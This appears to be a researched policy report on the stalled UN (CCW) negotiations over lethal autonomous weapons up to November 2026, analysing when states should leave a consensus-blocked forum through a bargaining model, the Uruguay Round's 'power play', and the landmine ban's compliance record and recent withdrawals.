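In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a treaty, and the next year a UN human rights investigator urged governments to adopt national moratoriums. According to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Brazil and France then suggested that the CCW take up the subject. Experts met from 2014, and in 2016 the members set up a formal expert group. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. It could not agree whether to follow them with a treaty, a political declaration or a clarification of existing law.

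At the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, most members asked for a binding instrument. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed it, and the conference told its expert group only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Switzerland and 15 other states protested that nobody should abuse the consensus practice. Three months later, Russia refused to adopt the expert group's agenda because sanctions had kept its officials from travelling to Geneva. The dispute took up two of the meeting's five days, and the group met informally behind closed doors for the rest. In its 2022 report, Human Rights Watch concluded that the CCW had run its course and urged states to negotiate elsewhere.

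The talks stayed in the CCW, and in 2023 its members gave the experts a more specific task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a text and revised it as governments commented. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of his draft, "within the CCW", as Reaching Critical Will reported. Other parts of the convention's work were barely functioning, and the members' 2025 annual meeting, planned for three days, lasted 31 minutes.

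The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of in den Bosch's presentation. The report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia and the United States had insisted on cuts. Human Rights Watch found that the final version no longer mentioned the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a system is predictable and reliable. The final version also covered only the laws of war, while earlier drafts had referred to all international law. Human Rights Watch still thought the report was a sufficient basis for a treaty.

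The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. It passed two more, by 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. The United States voted against only the third. The resolutions asked governments for their views and led to informal talks in New York, but they did not start negotiations.

On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a new resolution. It called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". With a majority that large, the supporters could have set up a conference under the Assembly's own rules, but they sent the question back to the CCW in Geneva, two and a half weeks before its next review conference.

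### The Seventh Review Conference

Supporters went to the conference with a proposal from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. An expert group would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Four of the seven governments had belonged to the core group behind the cluster munitions ban, so they knew how to run a separate process.

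Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the committee handling the issue, had already offered opponents more time. His draft of 23 October kept the goal of a protocol but spread 30 days of negotiation over 2027 and 2028.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a news aggregator's summary, attributes this to Russia's objection to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Delegates continued in informal sessions, much as they had in March 2022. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of several states that are not CCW members, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian broadcaster's summary of a report in The Guardian.

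KPBS's *Killer robots* reported that the United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for one year, and the American proposal would have ruled out a binding outcome in advance. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 still said the American delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept, while they accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and bad faith.

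Delegates argued over a few words through Friday night. Russia refused to accept "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, referred more diplomatically to "some delegations". At about 4.30 on Saturday morning the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. A News reported that the expert group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and that a binding protocol remains possible. Any member can still block that recommendation, or the protocol itself, in 2028.

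The dispute over procedure also kept the conference from reviewing how well members carry out the convention's existing rules, although that is one of the main purposes of a review conference.

The treaty's supporters could have blocked the compromise. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had urged them to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol. They let the compromise pass, as the pro-ban states had done over cluster munitions in 2006. Norway had another forum ready then, but blocking the text in 2026 would have left the supporters without a forum unless one of them was willing to provide one. A diplomat from a country that favours new law called the result "disappointing, but it could have been much worse", according to InfoCom, a Greek news site.

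The three mandates help explain why nobody has left. In 2021 the experts' task was to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument", and in 2026 to elaborate "an instrument". Each mandate goes a little further than the last, though none includes the word "negotiate". A government that walked out after any of these conferences would have had to explain why it was abandoning talks that had just moved forward.

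### Who opposed what

News reports agree that Russia is reluctant to accept binding rules but differ on which other governments are. KPBS also names the United States and Israel. Antena 3 adds Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which it says argued for a non-binding agreement. But the same article says that European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were open to one. Four of the six governments it lists as opponents belong to NATO, so the two statements cannot both be right as they stand.

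The First Committee vote provides a partial check. The five states that voted against the resolution were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), so none of the six voted against it. But the resolution asked for negotiations on "an instrument" without saying it should be binding, so a government that preferred voluntary rules could vote for it. Some of the six may well have wanted negotiations without promising a treaty. France reportedly tried to win support for a text that combined binding and voluntary parts, which would fit this reading.

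European governments were therefore divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland co-sponsored the proposal for a protocol, and Norway asked for "a strong negotiation mandate" in the First Committee. Britain had opposed a binding protocol in 2021. Antena 3's list suggests it still opposed one, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence for any one government's position.

The figure of 163 thus overstates support for a treaty. Campaigners who track official positions count 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. By September 2026, 76 had said they were ready to move to negotiations, and 70 of those were CCW members, still a majority of the convention's 128. But four of the five states that voted against the resolution are also members.

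### The routes open to the majority

The least drastic option is to stay inside the CCW. Article 8 of the convention lets any member propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all members for their views, and if a majority agrees, he must convene a conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the threshold at 65 members. The 70 that already support negotiations could meet it if no more than five backed out when asked to override Russia and the United States.

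The difficult part of this route is adopting a protocol at the end. Article 8 requires such a conference to adopt any protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted in 1980 without a vote. Opponents could therefore attend and argue that consensus still applied. If the conference did adopt a protocol, it would enter into force once any 20 states had accepted it, so no state could keep it from taking effect.

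The other two routes lead out of the CCW. Human Rights Watch compared them in 2022 by studying the landmine and cluster munition processes, which individual governments ran, and the nuclear weapon ban, which the General Assembly launched. It found that all three processes had a shared aim, decisions by vote, a firm deadline and broad participation, and that the CCW lacked all four. It recommended taking either route.

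| Route | What starts it | Who takes part | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8 conference | Agreement of at least 65 CCW members | Any state | Opponents could claim that adoption needs consensus |
| Assembly mandate | A majority vote in the General Assembly | Any UN member | Opponents can attend and seek to weaken the text |
| Separate conference | An invitation from one or more governments | States that endorse the aim, if the organisers require it | The hosts must recruit participants without a UN mandate |

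Campaigners and the ICRC took part throughout the separate processes on landmines and cluster munitions, but the Assembly process shut them out of the closed meetings that settled the text of the nuclear ban. The separate processes took 14 and 15 months. The nuclear conference was much quicker, which Human Rights Watch attributes partly to the absence of the ban's opponents.

The comparison cannot show how often leaving a blocked body fails, because all three of its cases ended in a treaty that entered into force. The nuclear test ban, which the Assembly adopted but which is still not in force, would have been a useful fourth case. Human Rights Watch, which made the comparison, has campaigned for an autonomous weapons treaty since 2012 and helped run the campaigns for two of the treaties it studied.

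### Would a treaty without the producers matter?

Those who want to stay in the CCW argue that a treaty without the main producers would do little. Russia, the United States and Israel would not join and could keep developing the weapons. Other governments that are building them, such as South Korea and Turkey, might also stay out. Some states add that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, so a separate treaty would mainly bind governments that don't have such weapons.

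The CCW has also gained some agreement from the opponents. Russia and the United States accepted its experts' report of September 2026, which says that human control is necessary. A separate conference could adopt stronger wording, but without their agreement.

Human Rights Watch and others reply that waiting does harm. The majority accepted a weaker text in September and a weaker mandate in November to keep Russia and the United States in the talks, and neither government promised to join a treaty in return. Meanwhile, the weapons are spreading. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told KPBS that individuals, armed groups and criminals can already buy or build some of them. If so, a treaty among willing states could do some good even without the main producers, because its members could control production and sales on their own territory.

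Supporters of leaving also expect a treaty to shape the conduct of states that never join, as they say the landmine ban has done. This is harder to count on for autonomous weapons. A mine in a field is evidence that someone laid it, but a drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as one that a pilot steered, and public information does not always show how much a human was involved in an attack. Outsiders cannot easily shame a government for breaking a norm if they cannot tell whether it did. A treaty could require its members to keep records of how their weapons select targets, but it could not require this of Russia or the United States.

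The reach of a treaty made outside the CCW would depend largely on governments between the two camps, such as Britain, France and Germany, which all eventually joined the cluster munitions ban. If they joined this treaty too, it would bind several states with advanced arms industries, but otherwise its members would mostly be states that do not make the weapons. Blanchard and Goussac, who interviewed diplomats from every UN regional group, found that governments weigh timing, legitimacy and likely participation when they choose a forum, but rarely discuss this openly. It is therefore hard to tell from public statements who would follow a government that left.

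### Since the conference

No government is reported, in news coverage up to 24 November, to have offered to host separate negotiations, proposed an Assembly conference or invoked Article 8. InfoCom attributes the idea of a process outside the CCW to observers and former military officers. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complaining that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", but he did not announce another forum. The ICRC urged states to find a way to deliver the negotiations that 163 of them had called for, but did not say where. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, asked governments to start work under the new mandate the following Monday.

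## When does it pay to leave, and when does the blocker keep its power?

States that wanted to ban landmines left the CCW within months of failing there, while supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have stayed for twelve years. Either choice can be sensible, depending on how the full agreement a government might get by waiting compares with the smaller one it could have now.

### Waiting compared with leaving

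Suppose an agreement that includes the blocker would be worth W to a willing state. Each year the block lifts with probability p, perhaps because the blocker's government changes or wins a concession elsewhere. Next year's gains count for a fraction d of this year's, because the harm continues in the meantime. If the willing states leave, they get a smaller agreement worth v. Setting it up uses resources worth c, so leaving is worth v − c.

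A year from now, a state that waits will either have W or be where it is today. If V is the value of waiting, then V = d(pW + (1 − p)V), which gives:

V = p·d·W / (1 − d(1 − p))

With W = 10, d = 0.9, v = 6 and c = 1, leaving is worth 5 whatever p is, while the value of waiting rises with p.

| Chance that the block lifts each year (p) | Average wait | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
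| 0.05 | 20 years | 3.1 | Leave |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 4.7 | Leave, narrowly |
| 0.11 | 9 years | 5.0 | Either |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 6.4 | Wait |

The break-even value of p is (1 − d)(v − c) / (d(W − v + c)), or about 0.11 here, but it changes a good deal with the other numbers. If d is 0.8, because the weapon is killing people every month, the break-even rises to 0.25, and leaving is better unless the state expects the block to lift within about four years. If a new forum costs 3 to set up instead of 1, the break-even falls to about 0.05, and waiting is better if the state expects the block to lift within about 20 years.

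The value of leaving also limits what a blocker can demand. When p is 0.1, a willing state's outside option (what it can get by acting without the blocked body) is worth 5. The state should therefore accept any weakened text worth more than 5 if the blocker will agree to it now, which lets the blocker remove almost half the value of the full agreement. If the smaller agreement were worth 9, leaving would be worth 8, and the blocker could remove just under a fifth.

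With fixed numbers, a state should leave immediately or never. Real coalitions often wait for some years and then leave, probably because they don't know p and revise their estimate after each failure. Suppose a government thinks p is equally likely to be 0.3, because the blocker is only bargaining, or 0.02, because it will never agree. Its average estimate is 0.16, and the break-even is still 0.11, so it waits. Each blocked year makes the lower figure more likely, and the average falls to 0.137, then 0.115, then 0.095, so the government leaves after the third failure.

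A blocker can delay other states' departure by making a series of small concessions. The CCW's three mandates on autonomous weapons may have had this effect, whether or not Russia and the United States intended it.

The calculation simplifies a lot by treating v and p as known. In reality, v depends on how many other states leave, and each may hesitate until the others move. Axworthy's deadline and the Oslo and Brussels declarations helped because they let governments see one another commit. The value of p depends on the blocker's decisions, which depend on what it expects the other states to do. Leaving can therefore change p, as the Oslo process seems to have done in the CCW. States can also leave without giving up their seats, and the pro-ban states used theirs to block the weaker cluster munitions protocol in 2011.

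### What the smaller agreement is worth

The value of v depends heavily on whether members can keep the benefits to themselves. Trade agreements often allow this, since a government can lower a tariff for some countries and not for others. But the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, had a most-favoured-nation clause that required members to extend any trade privilege they gave one country to every member. In the 1970s a group of members wrote side agreements on subsidies, technical standards and other subjects, because amending the GATT looked almost impossible. Patterson and Patterson (1994), in *The Road from GATT to MTO*, describe the resulting "free rider" problem of whether members that had refused to sign could still claim the benefits.

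Outsiders can't be excluded from many public goods, including those that environmental treaties provide. No third party can enforce such a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer staying in to leaving. The economist Scott Barrett built two models of these treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), and both indicate that the treaties can do little to improve matters.

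Suppose ten states share a polluted sea. Cleaning up costs a state 2.5 and gives each of the ten a benefit of 1, so no state will do it alone. If all ten clean up, each gains 7.5. But a state that leaves this agreement saves 2.5 and loses only 1 if the other nine carry on. The only group that holds together has three members, who gain 0.5 each. If one left, the other two would lose money by continuing, so they would stop and the one that left would gain nothing. The seven outsiders gain 3 each and pay nothing, so every government would rather be outside. For a founding member, v is 0.5 and W is 7.5.

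Outsiders can also undercut members. If a member of the Arms Trade Treaty refuses an export, the buyer may get similar weapons from a country that hasn't joined, so the member loses the sale without preventing the harm.

The other influence on v is how the states' efforts combine. Pollution control depends on the sum of what everyone does. A weakest-link good is only as strong as the smallest contribution. Smallpox eradication is the standard example, since one country with the virus could have reinfected the rest. A best-shot good needs only one sufficient contributor. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives the examples of a missile system for diverting an asteroid and a satellite positioning system. It adds that even these goods tend to be undersupplied, because each capable state would rather have another one pay.

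A blocker whose contribution is essential to a weakest-link good keeps nearly all its power, because v is close to zero without it. For a best-shot good, a coalition that includes one capable state can get almost all of W by itself, and the blocker's objection hardly matters. (An advanced AI system might be such a good if a few members of a joint AI lab could build it alone.)

The agreements made so far fall between these extremes. The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

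| Agreement | Where the benefit falls | What is missing without the blockers | v compared with W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Mostly where members clear mines or stop using them | Limits on the largest stockpiles | Fairly high |
| Cluster munitions ban | Mostly where members would have used the weapons | Limits on the main producers | Fairly high |
| Nuclear test ban | Everywhere | Restraint by states able to test | Low |
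| Arms Trade Treaty | Wherever diverted or misused weapons would have gone | Restraint by rival exporters | Middling |
| Nuclear weapon ban | Everywhere, if states gave up their weapons | Every existing warhead | Low, apart from any effect on opinion |
| MPIA | Members, in disputes with each other | Appeals in disputes with outsiders | Middling, at very low cost |

Landmines suited a separate treaty because much of the benefit is local. A country that clears its own fields gains whether or not Russia joins. A nuclear test ban is close to a weakest-link good, and its negotiators in effect treated it as a pure one by requiring 44 named states to ratify before it could take effect. The arms trade is more like the polluted sea, but exporters outside a treaty can also take the sales that members give up. That helps explain why supporters conceded so much in 2009 to bring in the United States,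 the largest exporter.

The MPIA differs from all the weapons treaties because its benefit is reciprocal and members can withhold it from non-members. Its value grows faster than its membership, since ten members form 45 pairs that could have disputes and twenty form 190. And c was low because Article 25 already existed and the WTO still provided the panels.

### Go-it-alone power

States that leave can also make the blocker worse off than it was before, and the blocker may then sign an agreement it dislikes. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber called this ability "go-it-alone power".

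Theories of international cooperation usually assume that states join an agreement because they expect to gain from it. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber argued that developing countries often joined trade agreements more to avoid being left behind by their neighbours than to gain from them. He used NAFTA, the North American free trade agreement, as a case. After the United States and Canada signed a free trade agreement in 1988, Mexican exporters to the American market faced Canadian competitors with better access. Mexico could not return to the situation before that agreement, even if it would have preferred to.

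Suppose a blocker values the existing situation at 0, the proposed agreement at −1, and being left outside after the others have gone at −3. Under a consensus rule, it blocks the agreement and keeps its 0. Once the others can leave, it can no longer keep the 0, so it signs the agreement and gets −1. Its signature looks like consent to an observer, even though it would still prefer the existing situation.

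Leaving puts pressure on the blocker only if the group gives it something that the group can take away. The landmine coalition had nothing like that to withdraw. After the Ottawa treaty, Russia could make, keep and use mines as before, and it lost at most some reputation. The MPIA likewise leaves the United States free to block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. With its 2021 regulation on countermeasures, the EU tried to supply the missing pressure.

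A coalition could try to create the same pressure for other goods by tying them to trade. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, note that trade cooperation is less open to free riding than, say, cutting emissions. They found that linking the two produces at best a coordination game, where each government's best choice depends on how many others join. Joining pays if most of the world trades freely only with countries that cut emissions, but not if few countries set that condition. A small coalition that starts alone may bear the cost of its trade barriers and attract few new members.

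The threat of leaving can also unblock talks without making the blocker poorer. In the arms trade talks, everyone knew that supporters might go outside the UN as the landmine campaign had done. Isbister and Tricot O'Farrell, two campaigners for the treaty, write in *Lessons learned* that this "concentrated minds". A blocker that expects the others to go ahead anyway has less to gain from objecting and may prefer to influence the text. But Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the arms trade text in 2013 even though they had every reason to expect a vote in the General Assembly.

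### How the Uruguay Round ended

The fullest example of go-it-alone power is the end of the Uruguay Round, the 1986–1994 trade negotiations that created the WTO. Richard Steinberg, a law professor who had worked for the US Trade Representative, describes the background in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (2009). For decades the large economies had exchanged tariff cuts with each other and cared little about access to small markets. Most developing countries in the GATT kept their own markets protected but still received the large countries' cuts under the most-favoured-nation clause.

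In the 1980s, American and European industries wanted more from developing countries, including lower tariffs and new rules on services and intellectual property. The GATT's members could launch the Uruguay Round in 1986 only by negotiating services separately from goods. Raghavan (1990) reports in *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform* that some developing countries' diplomats said privately that they would take little part in the talks on the new subjects and would not sign the results.

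The GATT's rules protected that plan. Two-thirds of the members could amend most of the agreement, but an amendment bound only those that accepted it, and any change to the most-favoured-nation clause needed every member's consent. Members that had accepted a fundamental amendment could "invite" the others to withdraw. The agreement had no provision for winding it up, but any member could withdraw on its own. Developing countries could therefore veto a change to the clause, but they could not stop the United States or the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the EU, from leaving the agreement.

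American officials called their plan "the power play". It worked as follows:

1. The United States and the EC would sign a new agreement, GATT 1994, with the same substance as the old GATT but legally separate from it.
2. They would withdraw from the old GATT, which would end their duty to give its members most-favoured-nation treatment.
3. Under the new agreement they would owe that treatment only to governments that accepted every multilateral WTO agreement, including the ones on services and intellectual property.

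A government that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. Diplomats called this all-or-nothing approach the "single undertaking".

Accounts differ on when the EC agreed. Beder's *Uruguay Round Negotiations* quotes Steinberg as saying that American negotiators began seeking support for the plan within their government in late spring 1990, and that the EC agreed to back it that October. Raghavan, reporting the same month on the two governments' informal papers, found the EC more hesitant. It thought that leaving the GATT at that stage would be unwise and would distract from the negotiations, but wanted to keep the idea for later "as a leverage" if too few countries accepted the results. Steinberg's 2009 account dates the joint decision to 1991. The dates are consistent if the EC accepted the principle of an all-or-nothing package first and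 the exit itself later.

Ministers failed to finish the Round in Brussels in December 1990, when the draft's section on a new organisation was still blank. A year later Arthur Dunkel, the GATT's director-general, issued a draft of the whole package that included a proposal for the organisation. The Round ended in 1994, and the WTO opened on 1 January 1995. According to a document in the WTO archive, all 125 GATT members would become WTO members once they had accepted the agreements and submitted their commitments on goods and services.

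The outcome fits Gruber's argument, but it doesn't prove that the developing countries ended up worse off than under the old GATT. The trade board of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, heard that tariff cuts on textiles, shoes and other important exports had been smaller than the general norm, that poor countries had lost part of the advantage that special low tariffs gave them, and that imported food and technology might cost more. The same record mentions new export opportunities. SUNS (1993), a newsletter critical of the rich countries' demands, reported that developing countries had gained little market access but some certainty in the rules.

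That certainty had some value because the old situation was already changing. Under Section 301 of its 1974 trade act, the United States was threatening to retaliate against practices that it alone judged unfair. Some governments may have accepted the WTO to get a court that could restrain the United States, so joining may have been a gain as well as a retreat. The WTO's binding dispute system gave them such a court until the United States disabled appeals.

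In an earlier article, *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), Steinberg argued that members opened trade rounds by bargaining within the rules but closed them by bargaining based on power, and that some members may have ended up worse off. He called consensus in the GATT and WTO "organized hypocrisy" because every state formally had an equal say while the EC and the United States dominated the agenda.

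### When the threat is empty

A threat to leave works only if the blocker believes it. In the model, the threat is a bluff unless leaving is worth more than waiting. If leaving is worth 3 and waiting is worth 4.7, a blocker that can work out these values has no reason to give way.

The power play had a weakness of this kind. The United States and the EC could plausibly shut out one small country that refused, but closing their markets to a hundred countries would have badly hurt their own importers and exporters. Developing countries might have defeated the plan if they had all refused. But each government had to decide without knowing what the others would do, and the worst result was to be one of the few left outside. The developing countries accepted the package, so nobody found out whether the two powers would have fully carried out the threat.

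Steinberg thinks the United States and the EC could not repeat their power play. Since the 1990s both have signed many bilateral and regional trade agreements, partly to put pressure on the countries left out. These agreements give the two powers an alternative to the WTO, but each contains its own most-favoured-nation promise, so their partners would keep their access even if the two powers left the WTO. By 2009 the EC had such agreements with about 40 countries and the United States with 15.

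Developing countries also learned to bargain together. In the Uruguay Round they tended to take common positions on single issues, and a rich country could break up such a group by offering one member a concession. In the Doha Round that followed, they tied several issues together so that each country had something to lose by defecting. Steinberg describes them as "effective veto-players" in those talks.

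His legal argument is weaker now than in 2009 because it assumes that large economies keep the promises in their trade agreements. The additional duties that Brazil is challenging show that the United States can raise tariffs on a trading partner without leaving the WTO. Such tariffs can still hurt a government that blocks, but a government that expects them whether or not it cooperates gains nothing by giving way.

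The e-commerce group had less leverage. When it went ahead without India in 2026, India lost nothing it already had.

### Whom leaving favours

In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs argue that the freedom to leave favours powerful states. They consider the split of international law into many separate bodies with overlapping tasks partly deliberate, while many lawyers regard it as an accident or as healthy competition. Benvenisti and Downs discuss strategies that include writing many narrow agreements, negotiating in one-off settings, and threatening to exit or switching regimes.

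They give three reasons why powerful states benefit. Narrow agreements leave weaker states fewer chances to build coalitions across issues. Unclear boundaries between institutions make it hard for anyone to fit the rules back together. Because the arrangement looks as if nobody designed it, nobody holds powerful states responsible for its faults. They conclude that only the powerful states can change it.

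The trade record supports the point about coalitions. Developing countries gained strength in the Doha Round by tying issues together, and every separate pact on digital trade or investment removes an issue they could have tied to others. This gives India and the African Group a reason to defend consensus even when they have no strong objection to a particular text. Weaker states' consent can also become rather thin. *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent* (Benvenisti and Downs, 2014) cites the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compared it to the consent people give when they upgrade their computer's operating system.

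The bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons are harder to fit into this argument, because weaker states pushed them through over the objections of much stronger ones. Middle powers used one-off conferences effectively in these cases, although Benvenisti and Downs count such conferences among the strategies of powerful states. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expects any new international order to come from cooperation among middle powers, regional bodies, and networks of officials, companies and campaign groups.

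Both arguments can be right, because a state needs much less power to leave than to make others follow. Canada and Norway could bring together enough willing states to make a treaty worth having, but neither could have closed a market that Russia or the United States needed. In 1991 the United States and the EC could threaten to close their markets to most of the GATT's members, and they got rules on patents and services that many of those members had not wanted.

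## Do agreements made without the blockers work, and do they last?

Middle powers have shown that they can conclude a treaty without the states that blocked it. The value of such a treaty depends on whether its members obey it, whether it changes what outsiders do, and whether members stay when they feel threatened. A treaty can do well on one measure and badly on another. Members of the landmine ban have destroyed tens of millions of mines, but five have left because they fear Russia.

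Much of the evidence comes from campaigners. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes a yearly *Landmine Monitor*, and its sister coalition does the same for cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch helped found both groups and contributes to both reports. The reports draw on public information and governments' own declarations, and state that they are not a formal inspection regime. They criticise treaty members as well as outsiders, but the groups that publish them want the bans to succeed.

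### What members have done with their mines

The landmine ban now has 162 members, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and 35 states are outside it. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stocks, which totaled more than 55 million mines, and 157 members report having no stocks. Greece and Ukraine still hold mines that they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010, respectively. Greece began sending its stock to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but the process stopped the next year.

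A good compliance record can mean little if a treaty only requires what its members would have done anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in general in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein similarly found that much of the members' good record under a monetary agreement came from the kind of state that had joined.

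The argument fits the many members that had few mines and no use for them, but it fits Finland and Poland badly. Finland stayed out of the landmine ban for over a decade because of its border with Russia, joined in 2012, and then destroyed about a million mines. Poland signed in 1997 but ratified only in 2012, after destroying most of a similar-sized stock. Both would probably have kept those mines without the treaty.

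Clearing mined land has gone more slowly. Thirty-two members have finished, most recently Oman in 2025 and Croatia in March 2026. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) counted another 32 members that still had clearance deadlines to meet, 26 of which had been working on clearance for 20 years or more. Members have relied heavily on their right to ask for more time, and 13 had requested extensions in 2025 by October.

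Members reported releasing about 1,115 square kilometres of land in 2024. They released 80% of it through non-technical survey, which uses records and interviews to establish that an area is not mined. The amount of land cleared or released fell in 2025, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a press release from the mine clearance charity MAG.

Members' armies have rarely used mines since joining the treaty. Ukraine is the main exception, and Thailand has accused Cambodia, another member, of laying mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denies. Armed groups are a bigger problem, and used mines in ten member states in 2024 and 2025, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria. The treaty binds governments, which are supposed to punish such use under their own laws, but more than 50 members lack adequate laws.

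### What the casualty count can show

Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. It was the third yearly rise in a row, according to an AFP report carried by the French site Boursorama (2026). The same report gives totals since 1999 of 49,859 people killed and 118,525 injured, which works out at about 6,200 a year, so the 2025 toll was above the average for the treaty's lifetime.

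President Clinton's figure of more than 25,000 victims a year in the 1990s was a rough estimate for the whole world, while the *Monitor* counts recorded cases and misses many others. Comparing the two would make the treaty look far more successful than it should.

The yearly count is also a crude test of the treaty because it includes people hurt by unexploded shells and home-made devices. In 2024 factory-made anti-personnel mines accounted for 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties, about a quarter, and improvised mines for 2,077. Half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a member. Still, the number of people hurt by factory-made anti-personnel mines, which a ban on making and laying them should affect most, had tripled since 2020 and was the highest since 2011.

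### Did the ban change what outsiders do?

*Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), by the political scientist Richard Price, is the best-known early study of the landmine campaign. It explains the ban by tracing how campaigners put mines on governments' agendas, tied them to older rules against indiscriminate weapons, and shifted the burden of proof to governments that wanted to keep them. Price could not test how the treaty affected states that refused to join, because it had not yet entered into force.

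Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) examines the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court, comparing what major powers outside each treaty did with how they explained it. Bower argued that the landmine ban had changed expectations even for non-members, so that a government using mines now had to justify or deny it. This method can detect influence that a list of members would miss. But governments often have several reasons for what they do, and the one they give in public may not be the one that mattered.

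The harder problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. Many governments might have given up mines anyway, because they were moving to other weapons or had no wars in which mines were useful. Comparing members with non-members doesn't settle this, since governments chose whether to join. The best available test is a single state that had reasons to use mines, stayed outside the treaty, and kept changing its policy.

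The United States fits this description. Its policy changed with almost every president:

| Year | US policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|
| 1992 | A moratorium stops exports |
| 1998 | Clinton aims to join the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon finds alternatives |
| 2004 | George W. Bush drops that aim but plans to give up mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves |
| 2014 | Barack Obama ends production and rules out use except in Korea |
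| 2020 | Donald Trump allows use outside Korea again |
| 2022 | Joe Biden restores Obama's limits and promises not to transfer mines |
| 2024 | Biden sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | The second Trump administration reverses Biden's limits |

For most of this period, the United States acted much like a member of the Mine Ban Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* notes that the United States produced no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave more money for clearance than any other country. It transferred no mines until 2024.

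The treaty cannot have caused the export moratorium, which is five years older. American forces also spent much of those two decades fighting insurgents. Minefields are of limited use against insurgents and can get in the way of the army that laid them. But the treaty clearly influenced the terms of the policy. In 2022 the Biden administration promised that, outside Korea, it would not "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. Those verbs come from the first article of the treaty, which the United States has never joined.

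Biden broke that promise himself. His administration announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, on 20 November and 2 December 2024, without giving types or numbers. Ukraine was a member of the treaty and had promised never to acquire such mines. The United States had followed most of the treaty's rules for two decades without joining, but now helped Ukraine break them.

The American military may have used mines again in March 2026. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the latest *Landmine Monitor* on images indicating that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran. The suspected system, GATOR, is one of the mixed systems that Clinton tried to exempt at Oslo. The evidence is not conclusive, and the treaty does not ban antivehicle mines.

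Among the other states outside the treaty, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia have recently used anti-personnel mines, with especially heavy use by Russia in Ukraine. Most of the remaining 31 do not appear to have used any. Bower's argument can explain their restraint, but so can the fact that most of them have not been at war.

### Five members leave

No state had left the landmine ban before 2025. On 18 March that year the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving together. They said military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their armed forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that his country would follow.

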